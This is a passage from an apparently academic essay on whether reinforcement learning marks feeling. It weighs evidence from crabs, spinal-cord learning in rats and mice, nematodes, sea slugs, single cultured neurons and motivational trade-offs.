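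The fourth uses abilities such as self-recognition and memory for particular events. Rats can remember the order in which they met several odours in different places. Mason and Lavery suggest changing how the rats feel as they meet each odour, for instance with rewarding brain stimulation, and later testing which odour they remember as going with the better state. Whereas Olds tested whether rats would work for stimulation, this experiment would test whether they remember the state it put them in, which is closer to what Panksepp wanted to know. A sceptic could still say the remembered state was unfelt.

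### Distant animals and machines

Most of these markers come from research on people and other mammals, and they can be much weaker evidence in an animal whose body works differently. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, describes how this happened with morphine. Morphine reduced the reactions of a mantis shrimp and a crab to electric shocks, which researchers took as a sign of pain relief. In a later experiment, shore crabs could escape a bright light by entering a dark shelter, where some of them received a shock. If morphine relieved pain, the treated crabs should have kept entering despite the shocks. Instead, they barely moved for about ten trials, whether or not the shelter gave shocks. In another experiment, crabs injected with acid in one leg rubbed the leg and held it off the ground, and morphine did not reduce this. Elwood concludes that morphine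 probably reduced the reactions in the early studies by making the animals less active.

He also argues that the criteria for pain should leave out chemistry that may be specific to some groups of animals, since crustaceans might dampen pain with other substances. This is reasonable, but he adds that people would certainly have claimed a positive result as support for pain. If a positive result would have made pain more probable, the negative result must make it less probable, if only slightly.

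Markers based on behaviour can be easier to apply across species. Hermit crabs live in empty shells and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood reports that when he and Mirjam Appel gave crabs increasing shocks inside their shells, crabs in a less preferred kind left at a lower voltage. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell. In a later study, fewer crabs left when the water smelled of a predator. In 2024 Barr and Elwood reported that shore crabs also make such trade-offs. The crabs more readily entered a shelter where they had been shocked when the light outside was bright and the shocks had been weak. Shore crabs are true crabs, for which the 2021 review had found little evidence on this criterion.

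Even good behavioural evidence may mean less when an animal's nervous system is very different from ours, because the animal may solve the same problem without feeling anything. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) argues that applying behavioural tests to insects makes sense only if different kinds of brain can produce consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness is identical to a process in the human cortex would not change their mind however many tests a bee passed.

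Machines are a harder case, because people can build them to pass a test. A program written to learn from reward will almost certainly learn whether or not it feels, so finding that it learns barely changes the probability that it feels. The same goes for a program written to weigh rewards against penalties, or to press one of two levers according to the value of an internal variable. Birch notes that critics of insect consciousness often argue that a robot could do what a bee does without being conscious. This shows that the behaviour does not guarantee consciousness, but the strength of the evidence from a bee depends on how often evolution produces the behaviour without consciousness, which the robot example does not show.

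### The New York Declaration

Researchers launched NYU's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) at a conference at New York University on 19 April 2024. According to Kimmela's *A New Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Jeff Sebo, Kristin Andrews and Birch initiated it, and 40 people signed at first. The declaration states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. It also states that the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum cephalopods, decapods and insects. It adds that when there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

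The second claim requires much less than showing that an insect probably feels. Someone who thinks a 0.15 chance is realistic could accept it on weak evidence. But a low standard makes it harder to say where to stop, and the Declaration names only the groups it includes "at minimum". Birch went further in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), a blog post that summarises part of the book, he thinks gastropods, the group that includes sea slugs, deserve further investigation. He seems fairly confident that nematodes only respond to stimuli, although researchers disagree about whether they make trade-offs. He rules out plants and single cells for lack of credible evidence.

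By late 2024 about 480 researchers had signed the Declaration. A critic writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, called its claims a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. In 2025 Klein and Barron criticised its method, which they said relies heavily on adding up behavioural markers. They accept this as a way of judging whether a group of animals is conscious, but say the approach "will always feel wanting" without an account of how and why those animals are conscious.

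Klein and Barron have a point about the liberalism objection. A list of markers can give a bee's learning more weight than a spinal cord's, but it does not explain why one would involve feeling and the other would not. Birch answers that researchers should collect the evidence first, because if they commit to a theory early, they will judge every animal by a theory that may be wrong. Klein and Barron's own theory shows this risk, since it starts from the assumption that certain brain structures are sufficient for consciousness. But a marker approach also has to estimate how often learning occurs without feeling, and theories differ on that too.

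## Does the isolated spinal cord learn by reinforcement?

The severed spinal cord is the most closely studied of the objection's test cases, and the dispute over it is older than the Law of Effect. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published a book on the cord's sensory functions, based partly on experiments with decapitated frogs. Alexander Klein's *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (2016) describes the most famous experiment as nineteenth-century textbooks presented it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid off with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

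Physiologists such as Marshall Hall had explained reflexes as signals that enter the cord and go straight back out to the muscles. Pflüger thought this could not explain how a frog finds a second way to reach the same goal. He concluded that the cord had its own consciousness, which became known as the spinal soul. The philosopher Hermann Lotze suggested instead that the frog had formed such habits while it still had a brain, and that it now carried them out mechanically.

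Later work shows that a brain can leave habits in the cord. Grau and colleagues describe experiments in which Jonathan Wolpaw's group gave monkeys fruit juice for changing the strength of a spinal reflex. After long training, Wolpaw cut the cord above the reflex circuit, and the change remained. Lotze's explanation would fail, however, if a cord learned something new after the cut. The frog experiment does not show this, because it involves no reinforcement. The frog changes feet because it has lost one, whatever the result of its first wipe.

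### Headless insects and a mechanical leg

In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge reported that headless insects could learn. A leg that received a shock whenever it dropped too low came to stay up, while the leg of a yoked insect did not. Ferguson, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, cite Horridge's work as a source of the yoked design they use with rats.

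Researchers soon tried similar experiments on rats with severed spinal cords and found that trained and yoked rats behaved differently. Most psychologists still rejected the claim that the cord had learned, largely because of an argument by Russell Church and a colleague. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) explain that argument in detail in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*.

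A trained leg can spend less time down than a yoked leg even if neither has learned anything. This would happen with two mechanical legs that jerk up when shocked, fall back at variable speeds and store nothing. Both legs get a shock as soon as the trained leg reaches the bottom, so the trained leg never stays there long. The yoked leg reaches the bottom first about half the time, and then rests there until the trained leg arrives.

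Grau's group answered by measuring how long the leg stays up each time. For every minute of training they calculate

average flexion = (60 − seconds spent down) / (number of flexions + 1)

A leg that flexes 18 times in a minute and spends 3 seconds down has an average flexion score of 57/19, or 3 seconds. A leg that flexes once and spends a tenth of a second down scores about 30 seconds. If the effect were purely mechanical, a trained leg would jerk more often than its yoked partner, so its average flexion should be shorter. If trained rats have longer average flexions than yoked rats, the mechanical explanation is wrong.

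### Training a rat's severed cord

In the surgery that Ferguson and colleagues describe, the experimenters anaesthetise an adult rat and cut its spinal cord at the second thoracic vertebra, in the upper back. They confirm the cut by looking at it, and later by checking that the hind part of the body is paralysed and that the rat does not cry out when they shock its leg.

*Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014) describes the training, which begins the next day. The rat lies in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and a thin metal rod taped to one paw. When the leg extends, the tip of the rod touches salt water and completes an electrical circuit, and a computer sends a shock to a muscle at the front of the shin. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the rod out of the water and ends the shock. Each shock lasts at least 80 milliseconds.

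The experimenters adjust the current for each rat until a single test shock makes the leg pull with a force of 0.4 newtons, about the weight of 40 grams. With weak shocks the legs soon stopped responding, and with very strong shocks they behaved like Church's mechanical leg. The increase in flexion duration that distinguishes trained rats from yoked ones appeared only at intermediate strengths, over 30 minutes of training.

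To find out whether the training had a lasting effect, the experimenters later made shocks depend on leg position for all the rats: trained, yoked and previously unshocked. They first readjusted the current so that all the legs flexed equally hard. The trained rats learned faster than the unshocked rats. The yoked rats did not learn at all, although their legs flexed most often and so they repeatedly experienced the consequence of flexing. The results were similar for the opposite leg.

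Further experiments measured how much uncontrollable shock blocks learning. A computer delivered 80-millisecond shocks at irregular intervals, averaging one every two seconds. Six minutes of this, or about 180 shocks, prevented learning for up to 48 hours, even if the shocks went to the tail. The hind paws became more sensitive to touch, so the legs had not gone numb. Numbing the cord with lidocaine before the shocks prevented the learning deficit, which suggests that the deficit arises in the cord. Rats that first received controllable shocks were also protected.

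Intact animals that have received shocks they cannot control often fail to learn to escape later ones, which psychologists call learned helplessness. Grau and colleagues note that the spinal failure resembles this one, and that the drug naltrexone temporarily reverses the failure in both intact rats and severed cords. The spinal results make despair a less secure explanation of the failure in intact animals, because a very similar failure can occur in tissue with no connection to a brain.

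### How much of the learning is in the cord

*Instrumental learning within the spinal cord* (2006), a review, places the neurons needed for learning in the lower cord, between the fourth lumbar and second sacral segments. But experiments in Grau and colleagues' 2024 review showed that these neurons do not keep the leg up once the rat has learned. After 30 minutes of training, the experimenters numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the leg or removed the relevant stretch of cord, and the leg stayed up each time. It dropped when they applied curare, which blocks the signal from nerve to muscle.

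Training had apparently strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle. The experimenters could lengthen flexion by stimulating the nerve and the muscle together, with no input from the cord. Longer flexion during training is therefore weaker evidence of learning in the cord than it first appeared. Later tests provide better evidence. Numbing the cord before training prevented learning, and a stronger junction in one leg cannot explain why the other leg learns faster.

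Experiments on mice have identified some of the neurons involved. Aya Takeoka's laboratory used a similar arrangement. VIB, one of the Belgian institutes behind the work, traces this arrangement to research on insects in its statement *Wired to learn and remember* (2024). According to RIKEN, mice with isolated cords learned to keep a leg up within ten minutes, while yoked mice did not. The next day the experimenters swapped the groups' roles. The mice that had learned still held their legs up, although the shocks no longer depended on what their own legs did.

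The team then tested six kinds of genetically modified mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Mice did not learn if the disabled neurons were those that express the gene *Ptf1a*, which lie towards the back of the cord. Silencing these neurons the day after training did not affect what mice had already learned. Recall depended on neurons nearer the belly side, which express the gene *En1*. When the experimenters silenced these, the mice behaved as if they had never been trained. Exciting the same neurons made the legs return to the safe position 80 per cent faster.

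*Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024) identifies the neurons needed for recall as Renshaw cells, which inhibit motor neurons. The neurons needed for learning filter signals from the leg, making cues to its position stand out. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor learning* (Bichara, 2024) reports that these neurons also became more active during learning and stayed that way.

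The mouse results seem to conflict with the finding that a trained rat's leg stays up without the cord. The two findings may concern different stages, since the rats were tested right after training and the mice a day later. Either way, the mouse work makes it much harder to dismiss spinal learning as an artifact of one laboratory's method.

### Whether the cord works to escape

A rat that learns to hold its leg up might be learning that lowering the leg starts the shock (punishment) or that raising it stops the shock (escape). Grau's group separated the two by changing the timing of the shocks. When they delayed both the start and the end of each shock by 100 milliseconds or more, the rats did not learn. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. The start of the shock, not its end, therefore reinforced the flexion.

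Grau and colleagues conclude in their 2012 review that it is wrong to call this "escape learning", and they speculate that escape may require a brain. This matters because the usual test for feeling in animals is whether they will work to obtain or escape something. The Yale cats described earlier learned both to end an electric current in their brains and to prevent it. Experiments on the severed cord have shown only that it can hold back a movement that brings on a shock.

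The objection can still use the cord as an example, because Rolls's definition of a reinforcer covers a stimulus whose arrival depends on a response. But the popular description of the cord as working to avoid pain goes beyond the evidence. A stricter test of escape would start the shocks at random moments, regardless of the leg's position, and end each one only when the leg rose above a set height. If the leg came to rise higher or sooner than a yoked leg, that would suggest that the end of a shock can reinforce a spinal response.

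The timing results also suggest a simple mechanism. In a trained rat, the shock always starts when the leg is in the same position. Grau and colleagues propose that signals about that position come to trigger a flexion, just as a tone that precedes a puff of air comes to trigger a blink. As the leg sinks towards the position where the shock starts, the signals make it flex a little, so the leg falls more slowly. In a yoked rat, the shock comes at varying positions, so no position predicts it.

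Severed cords can learn to respond to cues. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly gave a weak stimulus to one leg nerve just before a strong stimulus to another, and the weak stimulus came to produce a stronger flexion. The reverse order had no such effect, and the learned response faded when they gave the weak stimulus alone. Grau's group found that a cord learns less about a cue it has already received many times alone, and less about a weak cue that comes with a stronger one. Psychologists have traditionally explained these two effects by attention. Since severed cords show both effects, neither is good evidence for the kind of attention that might accompany awareness.

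Grau and colleagues predict from their mechanism that the cord would learn equally well if a therapist or a machine lowered the leg and a shock always followed at the same point. If they are right, spinal learning would look like Pavlovian conditioning in which the leg supplies its own cue, and a critic could say that no response is being reinforced.

But the same argument would apply to some learning in intact rats. Rats prefer the dark side of a box, but they soon stop entering it if they are shocked each time. On a popular account, the dark side becomes a cue for the shock, and fear of that side keeps the rat out. Anyone who excludes the cord because its learning is fundamentally Pavlovian would have to exclude these rats too. Grau and colleagues keep the term "instrumental" because the experimenter makes the shock depend on what the leg does.

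### Instrumental but apparently not operant

The distinction between instrumental and operant learning comes partly from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who separated responses that a stimulus elicits from responses that an animal emits without a particular trigger. Grau and colleagues class the cord's response as elicited, since the shock already makes the leg flex.

They give two reasons to think the cord would fail the test for operant learning. First, an experimenter can't freely choose whether a given outcome trains the leg to flex or to extend. The experimenter can set the height at which the leg must stay, but that is still flexion. Second, the experimenter can't train one response with a variety of reinforcers. They also think that earlier researchers provoked much of the opposition by treating the two terms as synonyms, and so claimed more for the cord than the results showed.

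Some sceptics go further and say that the cord does not truly learn, because true learning forms a link where none existed. Grau and colleagues reply that few laboratory animals would meet this standard. Rats that become ill after a taste and a visual cue learn to avoid the taste but not the visual cue, and if they are shocked instead, they learn the opposite. Even the tone in standard blinking experiments can cause some blinking before training. These examples show that intact animals also learn some things much more readily than others, but there is still a difference between a rat that can learn to press a lever, pull a chain or run a maze for the same food and a cord that has learned to hold up a leg.

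Work on walking hints at broader learning. Cats with severed cords recover the ability to step after weeks of treadmill training. If a stepping paw repeatedly hits an obstacle at the same point, the leg lifts higher and keeps doing so for several steps after the obstacle is gone. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes plans to identify the cells behind this kind of learning in mice with completely severed cords. The response is more complex than holding up a leg, but it still enlarges a movement that the obstacle already causes.

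### Three replies and their costs

A defender of defining valence by reinforcement can say that the isolated spinal cord fails the definition, but only if the definition requires operant learning. The cord meets the broader definition that doesn't require it. Meehl's requirement that a reinforcer strengthen any response the learner can learn may not exclude the cord. If flexion is the only response a severed cord can learn, a shock that strengthens flexion meets the requirement trivially.

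Requiring operant learning for valence excludes the spinal cord on present evidence, but the requirement needs a justification. A person who learns to lift a foot over a raised doorstep has modified a reflex, and it may well have hurt each time they caught their toe. The range of things a creature can learn may show how rich its mind is without showing which of its states feel bad.

Grau and colleagues hold that the cord learns but feels nothing. In 2012 they wrote that "subjects perceive no pain", because the cut has severed the fibres that carry the signals to the brain. Like the reports of people with spinal injuries, this is evidence only about the part of the body still connected to the brain. In 1875 The Spectator described physiologists using the same reasoning. They argued that because a man's legs can pull back from an irritant without his feeling it, a frog does not feel the acid.

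The remaining reply is that the cord learns and perhaps feels, which extends Pflüger's position to new evidence. *The curious case of the decapitated frog* (2018), Alexander Klein's later article on the dispute, names George Henry Lewes as an ally of Pflüger. Lewes treated purposive behaviour as a mark of consciousness, which commits him to saying that a headless frog is conscious. We can avoid this conclusion by rejecting that mark. But if a frog's cord can act as though it had a purpose while no experience guides it, then perhaps no experience guides purposive behaviour in people either.

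Klein argues that the experiments could not settle the dispute because both sides' intuitions were consistent with all the results, and that it ended around 1900 because one set of intuitions led to more productive research. Research on spinal learning has followed the same course. Experimenters have found the neurons involved, blocked the learning with drugs and suggested new forms of rehabilitation without supposing that the cord feels anything. This is a good reason to leave feeling out of a theory of how the cord works, but a much weaker reason to think that the cord has no feelings, because researchers can also trace the circuits for learning in an intact rat's brain without mentioning feeling.

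Someone who uses reinforcement only as a sign of valence need not accept any of the three replies. Klein allows that a mark of consciousness can mislead, but says that the exceptions need to be rare and, ideally, explainable. The severed cord could be an explainable exception, since its circuit already protects the leg and needs only a small adjustment. Mason and Lavery, who use the spinal results to reject simple instrumental learning as a sign of pain in fish, would say that such exceptions are too common.

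### Experiments that could decide

The most useful experiment would try to train a severed cord to make an arbitrary response. One group of rats would receive a shock whenever the leg dropped, as usual, and another would receive the same shock whenever it rose. The second group would have to learn to extend the leg even though the shock makes it flex. Other groups would be trained to make the same response for different outcomes, such as heat, pressure or the end of an irritation. Every group would need yoked controls and a common test the next day, preferably on both legs, so that changes in the muscle would not be mistaken for learning.

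Grau and colleagues' account predicts that the cord will fail. A single failure would prove little, because the experimenters might have chosen the wrong stimulus, but failure across many combinations would support the view that the cord does not meet an operant definition. Success would remove the main reason for excluding the cord and show that operant learning can occur without a brain. Operant learning would then be weaker evidence of feeling, including in the disputed case of decerebrate animals, which still have a brainstem.

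The experiment could not decide between those who think the cord learns without feeling and those who think it may feel, since both could accept either result. Evidence from people would be more relevant. Mason and Lavery propose an experiment to test whether a reward too faint to notice can teach people an arbitrary response. If it showed that such a reward can, even a cord that learned to extend its leg on demand would give no special reason to think the shock hurt.

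## Do nematodes and sea slugs meet the definition?

Nematodes and sea slugs are whole, healthy animals that learn as they look for food and avoid harm, so their learning is harder for a defender of the definition to dismiss as a laboratory oddity than learning in the severed spinal cord of an injured animal. Biologists also understand their nervous systems unusually well. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them. The sea slug *Aplysia* has many more neurons, but some are so large that experimenters can find the same one in different slugs.

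### Learning in worms

*C. elegans* crawls forward for a while, then reverses, turns sharply and sets off in a new direction. It can approach the source of a smell by turning less often while the smell is getting stronger.

Experience changes what the worm approaches. Worms usually crawl towards common salt, but after a few hours on salt without food they avoid it. Worms that go hungry without salt, or that feed while salt is present, do not develop this aversion. Worms also become more strongly attracted to some smells that have accompanied food. Well-fed worms on a surface that is warm at one end and cool at the other move towards the temperature at which they last fed, but hunger weakens or reverses this preference.

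A few neurons account for much of this learning. The sensory neuron that detects the salt plays a large part in the aversion, and a neighbouring neuron influences it by releasing an insulin-like molecule. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, a review of work on worms, fruit flies and *Aplysia*, concludes that the basic mechanisms of learning are much the same across species.

This learning is Pavlovian. The worm on salt goes hungry whatever it does, so it learns that salt predicts hunger. Its movements have not been strengthened or weakened by their consequences.

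A maze experiment that Eleni Gourgou and others reported in 2021 comes closer to meeting the definition. Worms found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and later headed for that arm when it held no food, apparently guided by touch and by the position of their own bodies. The worm's choice of arm led to the food, but the worm may have learned only that the feel of a certain arm goes with food, which would again be Pavlovian learning. The result also counts against Barron and Klein's claim that worms cannot return to a place where food used to be.

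A yoked control could separate the two explanations. *C. elegans* crawls on its side, so it turns either towards its belly or towards its back. Experimenters could use light to activate a worm's food-signalling neurons whenever it turned towards its belly, wherever it was, and give a second, yoked worm the same flashes regardless of its own turns. If only the first worm began turning towards its belly more often, it would have learned from its own actions.

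Without a result of that kind, nematodes are a doubtful example for the liberalism objection, although writers often cite them. They are a better example against theories that require only learning about value, as Carruthers's seems to.

### Learning in sea slugs

Walters, Carew and Kandel (1979), in *Classical conditioning in Aplysia californica*, showed that a chemical cue paired with a harmful stimulus soon affects how a slug flees. In 1981 they reported a broader effect after pairing shrimp extract with an electric shock to the head. In the presence of the extract, the slugs withdrew more strongly when touched, released more ink and fled faster, but they fed less. Because one cue altered so many responses, and in opposite directions, the experimenters compared the slugs' state to fear in mammals.

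The comparison with fear is reasonable as a description of how the state works, because a state that prepares an animal for danger in several ways at once is more like fear than a single conditioned reflex. But the learning is Pavlovian, and the experiment gives no evidence about whether the state is felt.

In 2002, Björn Brembs, Fred Lorenzetti and their colleagues in Houston reported evidence that *Aplysia* learns from its own actions. The slug grasps seaweed with a tongue-like organ, and a hungry slug sometimes bites when there is nothing to eat. The Houston group recorded from a nerve that runs between the slug's gullet and the nerve cells that control its feeding. The nerve was nearly silent during empty bites, but fired in bursts of about three seconds when the slug swallowed seaweed. They then implanted electrodes and sent similar bursts of current through the nerve to mimic the signal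 of swallowing food.

One group of slugs received the current after every bite for ten minutes. A yoked group received the same sequence of bursts regardless of its biting, and a third group received none. Between the first and second five minutes of training, the trained slugs' average rose from 11.4 bites to 15.1, while the yoked slugs' average fell from 11.9 to 10.2. The trained slugs also bit more than either of the other groups in a test without current, whether the test came immediately or a day later.

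The Houston group compared their method with experiments in which rats stimulate their own brains. When the slug bites or the rat presses a lever, a current follows and makes the response more frequent. By Rolls's definition, the current is a reinforcer for both animals.

The slug's learning is closer to operant learning than the severed spinal cord's is. The shock itself makes the cord's leg flex, whereas the current usually produced no visible response in the slug, so the reinforcer did not trigger the biting. But biting is how a slug normally gets food, and the current imitated a signal of food, so the response was not arbitrary. Olds's rats also learned to run a maze and cross an electrified grid to reach the current, and the Houston experiment shows nothing comparable. Someone who defines valence by reinforcement alone has to include the slug, but could exclude it by also requiring an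 arbitrary response.

### Reinforcing a single neuron

The Houston group next looked for the memory in a neuron called B51, which helps determine whether the slug's mouth movements take food in. When B51 receives enough current, it produces a plateau potential, a burst of activity that continues after the current stops. After training, B51 needed less current to do this. In one pair of slugs, the trained slug's neuron needed 6 nanoamperes and its yoked partner's needed 14.

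The trained slugs had bitten more, so their B51 neurons had been more active, and the extra activity might have caused the change. To test this, the experimenters removed B51 from untrained slugs and grew each neuron alone in a dish. They injected current into some neurons seven times in ten minutes, producing a plateau potential each time, and released a six-second puff of dopamine as soon as each plateau ended. Other neurons had the same number of plateaus and puffs, but each puff came 40 seconds after the plateau.

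Neurons that received dopamine promptly were easier to trigger afterward than those that received it late. In one example, the current needed to trigger one neuron fell from 0.8 to 0.5 nanoamperes, while a neuron that received dopamine late still needed 0.7. Lorenzetti, Baxter and Byrne (2008), in *Molecular mechanisms underlying a cellular analogue of operant reward learning*, then studied the chemical signals that activity and reward set off inside the neuron. They also developed a Pavlovian version of the experiment in the same neuron, with the chemical acetylcholine in place of the cue.

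These experiments make the liberalism objection harder to answer than the spinal cord does. A severed cord contains many neurons, and a defender of the definition might suppose that together they have some dim feeling. One neuron in a dish has no other neurons to combine signals with, no body to protect and no food to find. Yet it still becomes more or less likely to repeat its activity depending on what follows that activity. Reber holds that every living cell feels, so he would say that the neuron does too, but most people who define valence by reinforcement do not want to say this.

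The experimenters triggered every plateau with current, and they measured how easily they could trigger another, not how often the neuron produced one unaided. A defender of the definition could fairly object that reinforcement is supposed to change what a learner does.

Earlier experiments on brain tissue partly answer the question. The psychologist Larry Stein and his colleagues worked with slices of the hippocampus, where neurons keep firing after the tissue is removed from the brain. Stein and Belluzzi (1984), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Intelligence*, report that a neuron became much more likely to fire if they injected dopamine or cocaine after it fired. The same injections given regardless of its firing did not have this effect and tended to suppress firing. Several other substances, including serotonin, alcohol and salt water, did not work as reinforcers. Stein, Xue and Belluzzi later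 found, in *A cellular analogue of operant conditioning*, that larger doses of dopamine reinforced bursts of firing more strongly.

Stein's neurons fired spontaneously, but they were in a slice of tissue with many others. B51 was isolated, but the experimenters made it fire. An isolated, cultured neuron that fired spontaneously, and whose firing increased only when dopamine followed it, would combine the two results.

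An animal will keep working if the reward follows only some of its responses, and it usually relearns a lost response faster than it first learned it. Stein and Belluzzi found that the neurons they tested did neither, and they suggest that such features of operant learning belong to systems of neurons. A defender of the definition could therefore require these features for valence, though it is not obvious why feeling should depend on fast relearning.

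Stein and Belluzzi also compare an animal to an ant colony. From a distance, a colony moving towards a pile of sugar looks like one large creature, but the sugar attracts the individual ants. Stein and Belluzzi ask, "who tastes the sugar?" They propose that reward in the brain acts on individual neurons, and that the whole animal's learning results from many such changes. If they are right, the definition seems to apply to each reinforced neuron in a rat as well as to the rat.

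The defender's best reply is probably that only a whole animal can be reinforced. Dopamine doesn't benefit a cultured neuron, while food keeps a slug alive, so the puff of dopamine is only part of how a slug learns what is good for it. This seems right, but it adds a condition to the definition by making valence depend on what an animal needs. Reinforcement is then only one way the animal responds to its needs. The slug also still meets the definition.

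The experiments are less of a problem for someone who treats reinforcement as evidence of feeling. They show that the basic process can take place in one cell, which makes it more likely that simple animals could learn this way without feeling. Learning in a whole slug may also involve changes outside B51. The Houston group expected other neurons to change too, and *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning* (2022) looks for the effects of such learning in the combined activity of many *Aplysia* neurons. The dish experiments also partly answer Panksepp, who asked how rewards could work without feeling. A chemical that arrives just after a neuron has been active can make the neuron easier to activate again, and that explanation doesn't involve feeling. Panksepp could reply that in a whole mammal the release of the chemical depends on circuits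 whose activity is felt.

### A trade-off in five kinds of neuron

Someone who concludes that reinforcement is too common to define feeling may look for a more demanding sign, such as motivational trade-offs. A hermit crab's choice between escaping a shock and keeping a good shell, for example, seems to require it to compare good and bad things. But nematodes appear to make trade-offs too, and in 2023 Oressia Zalucki, Deborah Brown and Brian Key cited this to argue that trade-offs are not sufficient evidence of experience.

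Zalucki and colleagues suppose, but do not claim, that the worm is sentient. If feelings produce its trade-offs, then the neurons responsible for the trade-offs should be the neurons responsible for the feelings. They applied this reasoning to how the worm responds to the smell of dilute octanol, an alcohol that worms avoid. A worm surrounded by food stops almost at once, backs up a little and carries on. A hungry worm keeps going for longer before it stops, then backs up a long way and turns to search elsewhere. Zalucki and colleagues interpret the delay as a trade-off, in which the hungry worm puts up with the smell for the chance of food.

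They reconstructed the circuit from experiments by many laboratories, and it has five kinds of neuron, each a left and right pair:

1. ASH detects octanol. Worms without it do not react to dilute octanol.
2. AWC detects smells associated with food and is less active when food is present.
3. AIB receives signals from both ASH and AWC. When experimenters destroy it, hungry worms stop as quickly as fed ones.
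4. RIM loosens the link between AIB and AVA, which makes the response less like a fixed reflex.
5. AVA makes the worm reverse.

Chemicals released around the body adjust the circuit. When there is food, some neurons release serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. When food is absent, two other chemicals counteract this effect.

Zalucki and colleagues then compare the worm's circuit with parts of the human nervous system. In the spinal cord, signals from stretched muscles pass through layers of connecting neurons before reaching the neurons that move the muscle. The retina and the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, also have connected layers. But a blind person can see flashes of light when current stimulates the optic nerve, which bypasses the retina, and stimulating other visual areas can produce flashes when the primary visual cortex is damaged. Zalucki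 and colleagues conclude that such circuits are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience, and that the worm's circuit probably does not produce it. They therefore reject trade-offs as sufficient evidence of feeling.

### Assessing the comparison

The evidence that these five kinds of neuron are necessary and sufficient for the trade-off is incomplete. Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment had tested the response to octanol while selectively altering RIM or AVA, so the roles of these neurons are inferred from studies of reversing in general. Worms without RIM can still make long reversals. The results for AIB are also hard to reconcile, since destroying it makes hungry worms respond quickly, while reducing its activity makes fed worms respond slowly. But the exact list matters little, because even a circuit with ten kinds of neuron would be small, and researchers could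 largely explain it without mentioning feeling.

The comparison with human circuits is less convincing because the similarity is so general. Neurons that receive signals, combine them or pass on the result are found almost everywhere in a nervous system. The visual areas that Zalucki and colleagues credit with experience also have layers and connections between them, much like the primary visual cortex. If similarity to a circuit that doesn't produce experience were enough to rule out experience, those areas couldn't produce it either. Zalucki and colleagues also report that feedback connections outnumber forward ones in the human visual pathway, while forward ones predominate in the worm, and this difference might matter.

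The human circuits are also parts of a larger system. The retina sends signals to a brain, and the person can report how the brain interprets them. The worm's circuit is part of the animal's main control system, and the worm has no larger brain in which its feelings would otherwise arise. So evidence that a person needs more than a retina to see does not show that a worm needs something more to feel.

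Zalucki and colleagues reply that the brain can produce sensations of body position without the spinal cord and does not merely report experiences that arise there. They cite a tetraplegic patient who felt such sensations when current stimulated the cortex. This is good evidence about where the patient's experiences come from, but, like the reports of people with spinal injuries, it doesn't show whether the disconnected cord has experiences of its own.

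They also argue that inferring feeling from behaviour is a causal fallacy. Even if pain causes a person to avoid something, a worm's avoidance may have a different cause. This refutes the view that the behaviour proves feeling, but not the view that it is a marker of feeling.

Their comparison is more useful as an argument about checklists for sentience. By their count, *C. elegans* meets five of the eight criteria that Birch and colleagues applied to crabs and octopuses, including trade-offs and associative learning. On the 2021 review's scale, meeting five criteria is strong evidence of sentience, and true crabs also met five. Anyone who finds that implausible for a worm needs to explain why meeting five criteria is stronger evidence in crabs than in worms.

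### The kind of trade-off and its mechanism

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (2025), Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch agree that a trade-off alone is weak evidence of feeling, but argue that some trade-offs are much better evidence than others.

They first set aside trade-offs made by evolution rather than by the animal. A parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars has to decide when to leave one patch of hosts and look for another. Some wasps seem to follow an inherited rule, under which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met. The rule balances costs and benefits on average, but the wasp need not represent either. A motivational trade-off requires the animal itself to balance its motives when it makes the decision.

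The worm's case is less clear. In one set of experiments, a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both harmful, separated worms from diacetyl, a smell that usually means food. More worms crossed when the smell was stronger or the barrier weaker, and hunger made crossing more likely. Brown and Birch argue that a weighted sum can explain this. Let *a* be the strength of the smell, *b* the strength of the barrier, and *w* the weight that the worm's nervous system gives to the barrier. The worm goes forward if

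*a* − *wb* > 0

Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 6. If *w* is 1 in a fed worm, the total is −2 and the worm turns back. If hunger lowers *w* to 0.5, the total is 1 and the worm crosses. In some cases, two sensory neurons and one neuron that receives their signals are enough to compute this total.

Brown and Birch see no sign in this mechanism that the worm represents the food. Diacetyl attracts it directly, whether or not food is present. Bees do seem to represent food. In an experiment by Matilda Gibbons and others, bumblebees chose between a cool feeder and a hot one that could offer sweeter sugar water. They chose the hot feeder more often when the difference in sweetness was larger. The bees chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they remembered about each feeder. They made similar choices when all the feeders were empty, though that test included only ten bees.

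The same behaviour can also come about in ways that do or do not involve feeling, and Brown and Birch give seven possible mechanisms:

| How the animal makes the trade-off | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|
| It weighs felt pleasures and pains in a deliberate decision | Yes |
| It feels several things at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Several states compete before it feels any of them, and the winner becomes the feeling that drives it | Yes |
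| Felt rewards and punishments have trained a habit | Yes, during the training |
| Unfelt states suppress one another | No |
| An unfelt reward signal has trained a habit | No |
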